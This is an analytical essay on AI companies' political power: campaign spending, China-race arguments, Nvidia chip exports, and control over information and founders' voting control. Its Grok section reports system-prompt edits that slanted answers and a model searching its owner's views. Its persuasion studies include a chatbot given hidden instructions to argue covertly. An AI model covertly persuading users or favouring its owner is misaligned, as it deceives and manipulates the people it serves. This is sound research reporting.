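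Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared the outcomes of 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups had wanted. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent Americans supported it, and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. Organised interest groups also had an effect. The views of the average citizen made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for affluent Americans and interest groups.

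Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about 90% of these policies. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page had already acknowledged that ordinary people often get what they want, but said this happens because affluent people want the same thing. When two groups agree so often, their influence is very hard to separate statistically.

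Both findings can be true because whether donations change votes is a separate question from whose preferences prevail. Wealthy people may get their way through shared backgrounds, expert advice or control of jobs without donating at all. Gilens and Page also defined "affluent" as the top tenth of earners, which includes many people who don't want a data centre nearby, so their result is weak evidence about the influence of a few AI founders.

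The puzzle of why companies give so little applies to AI too. The Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. AI donors gave $180 million, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the two companies' combined value. The donors may have learned that more money would buy little, or they may have only started giving.

### Influence that election results miss

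A count of races won misses successful deterrence, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid being targeted never faces the spending. It also includes wins in safe seats, where the candidate didn't need the money. Donors may fund those candidates so that they will be grateful and take the donors' calls once in office.

Win rates also don't measure agenda-setting, the form of influence that the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named most often. In the Bores race, both the attack on Bores and most of his outside help came from networks that AI companies or their investors fund. The networks disagreed about state laws and safety rules, but neither side had a reason to pay for ads about breaking up the companies or taxing them more. Some ads don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune found no explicit mention of it in one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, on which American Mission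 spent about $372,000. A candidate who wins will know who paid for such an ad, but voters can't use it to weigh a company's views on AI.

A better test of deterrence would compare what legislators propose before and after an attack. Crypto offers some evidence of deterrence. In July 2025, eight months after Brown lost his seat, Congress passed the law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to currencies such as the dollar), with the votes of 18 Democratic senators. President Trump and most Republicans also wanted the law, so fear of Fairshake was at most part of the reason it passed.

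For AI, the evidence from 2026 mostly points against this. In the months after Bores lost, members of Congress proposed stricter bills than before, and the revised FRONTIER Act no longer included a provision to override stronger state laws. Perhaps even more legislators would have proposed stricter bills without the threat of industry spending, but there is no way to observe that.

### The backlash

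People who doubt that AI companies can buy political dominance can point to the public reaction. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in key races. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a September CNN poll cited by Rouhandeh found that more than 75% of respondents were worried about AI's growth. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

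This matters more than a few lost races because it suggests that political spending can weaken a company. Andrews attacked Graham for having the industry's support. If taking AI money loses a candidate more votes than the ads win, a richer donor gains nothing by giving more, and the threat of attack becomes much less effective. The railroad in California had a similar problem by 1910, when Hiram Johnson won the governorship by campaigning against it.

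But people were mostly angry about things they can see, such as buildings, electricity bills and jobs. Few voters will read a preemption clause or the rules on who may audit a frontier model. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies do best on technical subjects that voters ignore, where lobbying and expertise matter more than election spending. The AI companies' lobbying budgets were still growing in the autumn of 2026, and Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

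## The race with China as an argument for favouring AI companies

Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that help China get ahead in AI. Companies can also argue directly to officials that a policy would help China, without winning any elections. The argument works best for a national champion, a company that a government protects or favours because it sees the company's success as the nation's. A safety rule that slows such a company, a tax that leaves it less money for chips, or a lawsuit to break it up can look like help for a foreign rival.

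Technology companies used this argument before the current AI boom. In 2018 a photographer took a picture of the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to call American technology companies a key asset and say that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones.

Officials find the argument hard to resist partly because they get little credit when a safety rule prevents an accident. But if they approve a rule and a Chinese model later takes the lead, critics will blame the rule whether or not it made any difference.

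### What the companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that in the global AI competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

The companies then cited the rivalry to support specific requests. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lacked a fair use right to copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Meta said America needed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to stay ahead of China. Anthropic cited the rivalry in asking for some extra regulation, but also for a great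 deal of electricity, warning that a shortage could push American developers to train their models abroad.

| Company | Some of what it asked for | What the plan did in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws; a right to train on copyrighted work; faster approval of data centres and power lines | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, but overrode no state law; left out copyright; backed faster permits |
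| Google | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; copyright exceptions; lighter export rules for cloud companies | The same on state laws and copyright; promoted exports of American AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports; government testing of models for security risks; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Backed stricter enforcement of export controls; gave a Commerce Department centre a testing role; set no power target |
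| Meta | Freedom to release open-weight models; confirmation that training on public data is fair use | Encouraged open-weight models; left out copyright |

The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, also called for the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under President Biden, so that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission had opened inquiries into OpenAI and Microsoft during Biden's presidency.

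The overlap between the requests and the plan is only modest evidence of influence, since the administration already wanted fewer rules and more data centres. The companies had the least success with requests that would have hurt other groups, such as states, which kept their laws, and authors, whose lawsuits continued. Within weeks of the plan, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

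### AT&T and the Pentagon

AT&T used a similar argument twice and succeeded once. The company ran most of the American telephone system, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the two. AT&T was an important military contractor. It helped develop the Nike anti-aircraft missiles and managed, without taking a profit, the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia.

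In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that splitting up AT&T would harm national defence. A House committee later found that the company had supplied much of the letter's text. At his confirmation hearing that January, Wilson, who had previously run General Motors, said he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, "and vice versa".

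The case ended in a settlement in January 1956, without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most unregulated businesses and license its existing patents for free. The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the free licences produced a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications but not within it, where AT&T could still shut competitors out.

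The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the department to drop the case, because the military depended on AT&T's network and wanted one company to run it. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, said he would litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982, and its local telephone service passed to seven regional companies on 1 January 1984.

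| | The 1956 settlement | The 1982 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | No trial had begun | The trial was nearly over |
| Who decided for the government | An attorney general who wanted to settle | Baxter, because the attorney general had been a director of an AT&T subsidiary and stood aside |
| Competitors | Very few | MCI and others, which had sued AT&T themselves |
| What AT&T gave up | Free patents and entry into new businesses | Its local telephone companies |
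| What AT&T kept or gained | The whole telephone system | Long distance, Western Electric, and permission to enter computing |

The trial probably mattered most. Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case after hearing the government's evidence, so AT&T had good reason to expect to lose. Luck also mattered, since a different attorney general might have listened to Weinberger. The settlement addressed the Pentagon's concern with a much narrower measure, requiring the new local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

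Defenders of large American companies reply that AT&T's break-up later hurt the United States, because it no longer has a major maker of mobile network equipment and Huawei, a Chinese company, became the world's largest. The timing doesn't fit this well, because AT&T kept its equipment business until 1996, then spun it off as Lucent, which collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2001.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

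Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, argues that selling them to China helps the United States because Chinese developers who build on American chips will remain dependent on them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China already had AI and the question was whether its market "will run on American platforms". In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing that China still couldn't make enough frontier chips for its ambitions and that the United States should use this weakness.

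Anthropic also wants tighter controls. Each company's view of the national interest suits its own business, since Nvidia sells chips while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese models. But Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. An executive put the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nvidia persuaded the president to allow sales of its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. Huang told lawmakers under oath on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, also reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, including Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

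This arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve exports. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 580,000 chips would cost $17.4 billion, and the government would receive $4.35 billion. The officials who judge whether a sale endangers national security would lose the government money each time they refused one. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Their account is consistent with the revenue having influenced him, but it doesn't show that it did.

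The 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but it would rather pay than lose the sales. Congress could ban the exports or the payments, but by early December it had only investigated them.

China's government has done more than Congress to limit the sales. In July 2026 Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company must keep most of the chips it may buy outside mainland China. Nvidia has therefore gained much less than one would expect from the number of American licences.

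### Who would gain from limits on Chinese models

American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. The Republican chairs of two House committees called for limits on these models the following month. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which small and rural carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

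Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They do not propose a general ban. They also want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to tell agencies to use their products. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* names Meta, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines as American developers of open-weight models, so these companies would gain most directly from the measures.

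OpenAI and Anthropic could gain too, because cheap alternatives limit what they can charge. In the earlier example of lock-in, if the rival charging $5 million a year were Chinese and the government barred it, the only rival left would be the one charging $20 million. The supplier could then charge $15 million a year more for the same product.

*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups warned the administration in July that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The startups were also protecting their own costs. The large companies disagree among themselves too. OpenAI's 2025 submission suggested bans on some Chinese models, but in July 2026 it signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter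 from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, presents openness as a way for America to keep its lead. The letter never mentions China, as noted by CNAS (2026), a think tank that considers the Chinese threat real but opposes a ban.

The chairs consulted frontier AI developers, whose products compete with the models under review. One American developer said publicly in September that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Competitors have an incentive to raise such alarms because they would profit from limits. But the security concern doesn't rest only on their claims, because NIST, the government's standards agency, found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

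The chairs' argument about dependence is weaker for models that American companies have already downloaded, because Beijing can't switch those off the way OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off a customer who reaches a model through their servers. But Chinese developers can stop publishing new versions or tighten the terms, and the chairs report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

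### How much the race justifies

Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, calls giving up safety oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy. The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and moving faster makes the country safer. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If both countries drop their safeguards to gain a temporary lead, both end up with similar capabilities and less protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI they can't control.

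The claim that good regulation can speed up innovation is less well supported. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a factory that redesigns a process to pollute less may have little in common with an AI developer that has to test a model before release.

The main reply is that the rivalry is real and falling behind would be harmful. An adversary with better AI could gain an advantage in cyberattacks or war, and other countries might come to depend on its technology. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, made the hawkish case to Congress in April, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This is compatible with Abiri's 2%, because a model several months older can score almost as well on a test. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher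 who testified at the same hearing, said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI widely rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If so, there may be no single finishing line at which a short delay would decide the race.

A seven-month lead also allows a rough estimate of how much a rule would help China catch up. If a testing requirement delayed every American release by one month, the lead would fall to six months and stay there. If a rule slowed American research by 10%, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months each year and disappear in just under six years, assuming China kept its pace. Audits and incident reports mostly resemble the testing requirement, so the race is a weak argument against them. It is a stronger argument against limits on research, especially if AI starts to speed up its own development and each month matters more.

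People who take the rivalry with China seriously also have reasons to restrict American companies. They might require better security against theft, or forbid chip exports that Nvidia wants. A company's national security arguments deserve suspicion if it uses them only to seek fewer duties for itself.

A state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind, so lasting restraint would need international verification. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points this out in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates AI companies' political influence as reversible. But he thinks this influence can make states less willing to accept verification and worsen society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse.

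### The state's hold on its champions

A government that treats a company as a national asset will also want a say in how it behaves. The settlement that saved AT&T kept it out of computing for a quarter of a century. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that an export restriction in mid-2026 held up Anthropic for two weeks before it got limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model.

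Nvidia is more exposed because it needs a licence for every sale of its advanced chips to China. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of future sales of its better Blackwell chips as well. The same week, Trump said he had thought about the government taking a stake in the company.

The government even had a part in deciding who runs Nvidia. Huang resigned in November after press reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after input from "senior levels of United States government" (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board hasn't said what that input was, so officials may only have answered a security question.

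Nvidia's closeness to the White House has not made either easier for Congress to supervise. Before Huang testified, White House lawyers sent his team guidance urging him to be thoughtful about what he disclosed, though his lawyer said they had not told Huang to withhold anything. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) complains that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

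## AI companies' control over information

Companies use the argument about China mainly on officials, but they could also try to change what the public believes, now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Orbán's allies had to pool hundreds of outlets to dominate Hungary's news, whereas an AI company can change what its chatbot tells everyone by editing a few lines of text.

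A developer controls what its chatbot says, a social network controls which posts people see, and a publisher controls what news gets written.

### What companies may do and must disclose

| | Chatbot answers | Social media feeds | News sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a company can slant them | Training, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) | The rules for ranking posts | The choice of stories and sources |
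| What US federal law makes it disclose | Neither its instructions nor its political aims | Nothing about how it ranks posts | Not its owners, though political committees must put their names on their own websites and ads |
| What EU law makes it disclose | That the user is talking to an AI | The main ranking criteria; the largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling | That AI wrote a text on public affairs, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

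In the United States, companies can usually slant the information they provide without breaking the law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as speech protected by the First Amendment, much like a newspaper's choice of articles. Courts have not settled how far this protection covers chatbots. A company that promised a neutral chatbot and secretly slanted it might break consumer deception laws, but regulators would have to detect the slant before they could act.

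### Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X, the social network where Grok answers users in public.

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets users read, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users reported the line on 23 February and xAI removed it the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). It had probably been there for a few days at most, since Grok 3 had come out only the week before. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked for approval, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin also said that Musk wasn't involved.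 Outsiders can't check his account, but if it's true, a single employee was able to change what the chatbot told people about the company's owner and the president.

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics, and that the behaviour lasted a few hours.

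Nearly two days after the change to Grok, xAI called it an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had apparently hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear too often (Newsday, 2025). If so, a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

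The July case was different because nobody seems to have ordered it. On 10 July, users reported that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinion when they asked for its own on a controversial subject. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch saw the same behaviour on immigration and abortion, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025). Users could see this because Grok displays its searches and some of its reasoning.

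In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) got the chatbot to look up Musk's opinion on his first attempt, but found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that when asked for its own opinion, the model searched for Musk's because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis". A chatbot can therefore favour its owner without anyone at the company intending it.

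xAI also made one change openly and on purpose. Early that month it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, which led users to accuse it of a rightward tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. The line was still in the prompt when Willison read it on 11 July.

### How well chatbots persuade people openly

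Slanted answers matter more if chatbots are good at changing minds, and in trials they have been better at it than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

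The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift towards the position argued, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
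| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

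In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised about 7 pence extra. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

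Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to them, since the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A company's record of giving its models slanted instructions is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it could have, and Anthropic's models need at least as much outside scrutiny as xAI's.

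### Eight weeks of covert argument

These trials paid people to sit through an argument, which they might not do at home. To test something closer to ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

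- One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction argued. The covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert argument produced a small shift, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's and only just statistically significant.

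The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to everyone's version of the chatbot, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Those who encountered the argument shifted their views only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a real discussion.

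Compared with other participants, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but used it about as much during the study.

A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, who gave the chatbot restrained instructions. It could make the chatbot argue harder, train the slant into the model itself or maintain the slant for years, though weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

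Even a 1-point effect could decide a close race. If a third of voters used one chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the first candidate would lose a third of a percentage point and the second would gain it, changing the gap by about 0.67 points. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than that in 2020. This scenario is closer to a worst case than a forecast, though, because only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

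### How X's feed changes political views

A social media feed can show people political content they didn't ask for. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a field experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. About half the posts they collected from users' feeds were political.

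About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime than those who stayed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but their party loyalties didn't change.

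Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continue to see in a chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The influence is harder to reverse because people's opinions don't change back when they return to the old feed.

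X's algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. A platform can therefore reduce the press's reach without buying any news organisations.

None of this shows that Musk meant to move users to the right. Before he bought the company, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) had found that Twitter's feed favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. An algorithm that rewards engagement could produce the same pattern. The 2023 experiment was run about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X may have changed its feed many times since. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from other users, which would weaken the comparison between switching the algorithm on and off.

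The owner of a social media feed could shift opinion by changing how posts are ranked. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an independent experiment in which researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party, and few understood what the researchers had altered.

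### A news site without reporters

Companies can also produce the news themselves. In the study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett writes that an AI company seems to have paid for an AI-written news site "focused on discrediting critics". The original report on the site makes a weaker claim about the funding and describes it as covering a much wider range of subjects.

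In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted to interview him for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin passed it to the watchdog The Midas Project, whose investigation, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026), found no such reporter. The site had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. An AI detector rated 69% of them as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. The site's public code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". At least one real expert, a Harvard professor, had given the site comments believing that independent journalists ran it.

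Johnston's evidence that the site was AI-generated is strong, but the evidence about who paid for it is indirect. Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus, posted or shared two of the four X posts that linked to the site. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the connection "not a smoking gun", and Johnston found no payment from the super PAC or OpenAI to the site.

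Only about 15% of the articles covered AI. Others favoured drug makers, crypto companies and Republican Senate candidates, and several matched the interests of other Novus clients. The site may therefore have been a tool that a public relations firm used for many clients, perhaps including allies of AI companies. Some articles targeted critics of AI, but "focused on discrediting critics" overstates how much of the site was about them.

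The site also had almost no readers. OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from it, and it had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The site may have been meant partly for machines, since its settings invited AI companies' web crawlers. Unread articles could still influence what chatbots say, though nobody has shown that these did.

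Partisan sites that look like local newspapers predate generative AI. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes one that had spent more than $80,000 since 2021 promoting its stories on Facebook. AI makes such sites cheaper to write, but they still have to attract readers.

### Rivals and detection

Competition limits how much one chatbot can influence its users, because a user who distrusts its answers can ask another within a minute. It limits the social network X less, because leaving means losing the people one follows. Competition also fails where companies share an interest. All of them might gain if people came to oppose higher taxes on AI companies, and a user who compared several chatbots wouldn't notice a slant they shared.

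Outsiders can test chatbots for slant. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that ask chatbots the same questions over time and check whether the answers become more political. A slant has to appear in the answers to influence anyone, so an audit could find one even if the company had introduced it through training and left no trace in the prompt. The Grok incidents were easier to detect because users could read the prompt, see the searches or notice answers unrelated to the question.

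Social media feeds are hard to audit because each user sees a different one, and researchers need the platform's data to compare them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. No US federal law gives researchers a similar right of access.

Labels probably help less than audits. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which telling readers that AI had written a message about public policy did not make it less persuasive. Knowing who paid for a message, or what instructions a chatbot had received, might matter more to readers, but the experiment didn't test that.

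Users and journalists exposed all three Grok incidents within days, so a company probably could not run a crude campaign secretly for long. But they could not force xAI to fix anything. xAI chose to reverse the two changes it called mistakes and to correct the searches for Musk's views. If it had defended this behavior as editorial policy, American users could have switched to another chatbot but would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

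## How company influence becomes the personal power of founders

When Grok gave slanted answers, only xAI could correct it, and Elon Musk controlled xAI. Most chief executives have less freedom than Musk. A board elected by investors can dismiss them, staff can refuse an order or leave, and shareholders can sue them for enriching themselves at the company's expense. A company can therefore have great influence over a government while its chief executive has little personal power, because he might lose his job if he used that influence for his own ends.

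These checks mainly protect investors and staff. If investors had been able to replace Dario Amodei during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, they might have picked someone who would drop the limit on mass surveillance to save the contract. But the checks require more people to agree to a decision, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist.

### How few shares a founder needs

If every share carries one vote, founders need more than half the shares to be sure of winning a shareholder vote. Most fall below that as they sell shares to raise money. Many technology companies keep founders in control by creating two classes of shares. Founders and other insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes per share, while the public gets one, as Fortune (2026) reports.

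Suppose a company has 11 equal shares. The founder owns one share with ten votes, and outside investors own ten shares with one vote each. The founder has put up 1/11 of the equity (9.1%) and has half the votes. In general, if the founders own a fraction *e* of the equity and each of their shares carries *k* votes, then

founders' share of the votes = (k × e) ÷ (k × e + 1 − e)

They reach half when e = 1 ÷ (k + 1).

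| Founders' share of the equity | Votes at 1 per share | Votes at 10 per share | Votes at 20 per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% | 67% |
| 13% | 13% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 83% |

A founder who starts with 20% of the equity and ten votes per share can sell more than half of that stake and still have half the votes. Outside investors then can't replace the board, and directors whom the founder can replace are unlikely to dismiss him.

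The usual defence of multiple share classes is that founders can plan for the long term if impatient investors can't remove them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that fit this. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors are more willing to give up votes in a company they expect to do well, so the structure may not have caused the better returns. The figures also measure only what shareholders earned, not the effects on anyone else.

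Votes also protect a founder less when the company is short of money. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork, but he resigned as chief executive in September 2019, after its planned share sale collapsed and the company's largest investor turned against him.

### Four companies

| | Anthropic (October 2026 filing) | OpenAI (after its 2025 restructuring) | Meta | SpaceX, owner of xAI |
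|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls most shareholder votes | A company owned by the seven founders, with 50.1% | No founder; a nonprofit foundation controls the company | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Musk, with about 84% |
| Their share of the equity | About 10% | 26% | About 13% | More than 40% |
| Who picks the directors | A trust picks four of seven, the founders three | The foundation picks all of them | Zuckerberg | Musk |
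| Who could remove the chief executive | The board | The board | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Only Musk |

At Meta, a typical case, Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). The formula gives the same result for ten votes per share.

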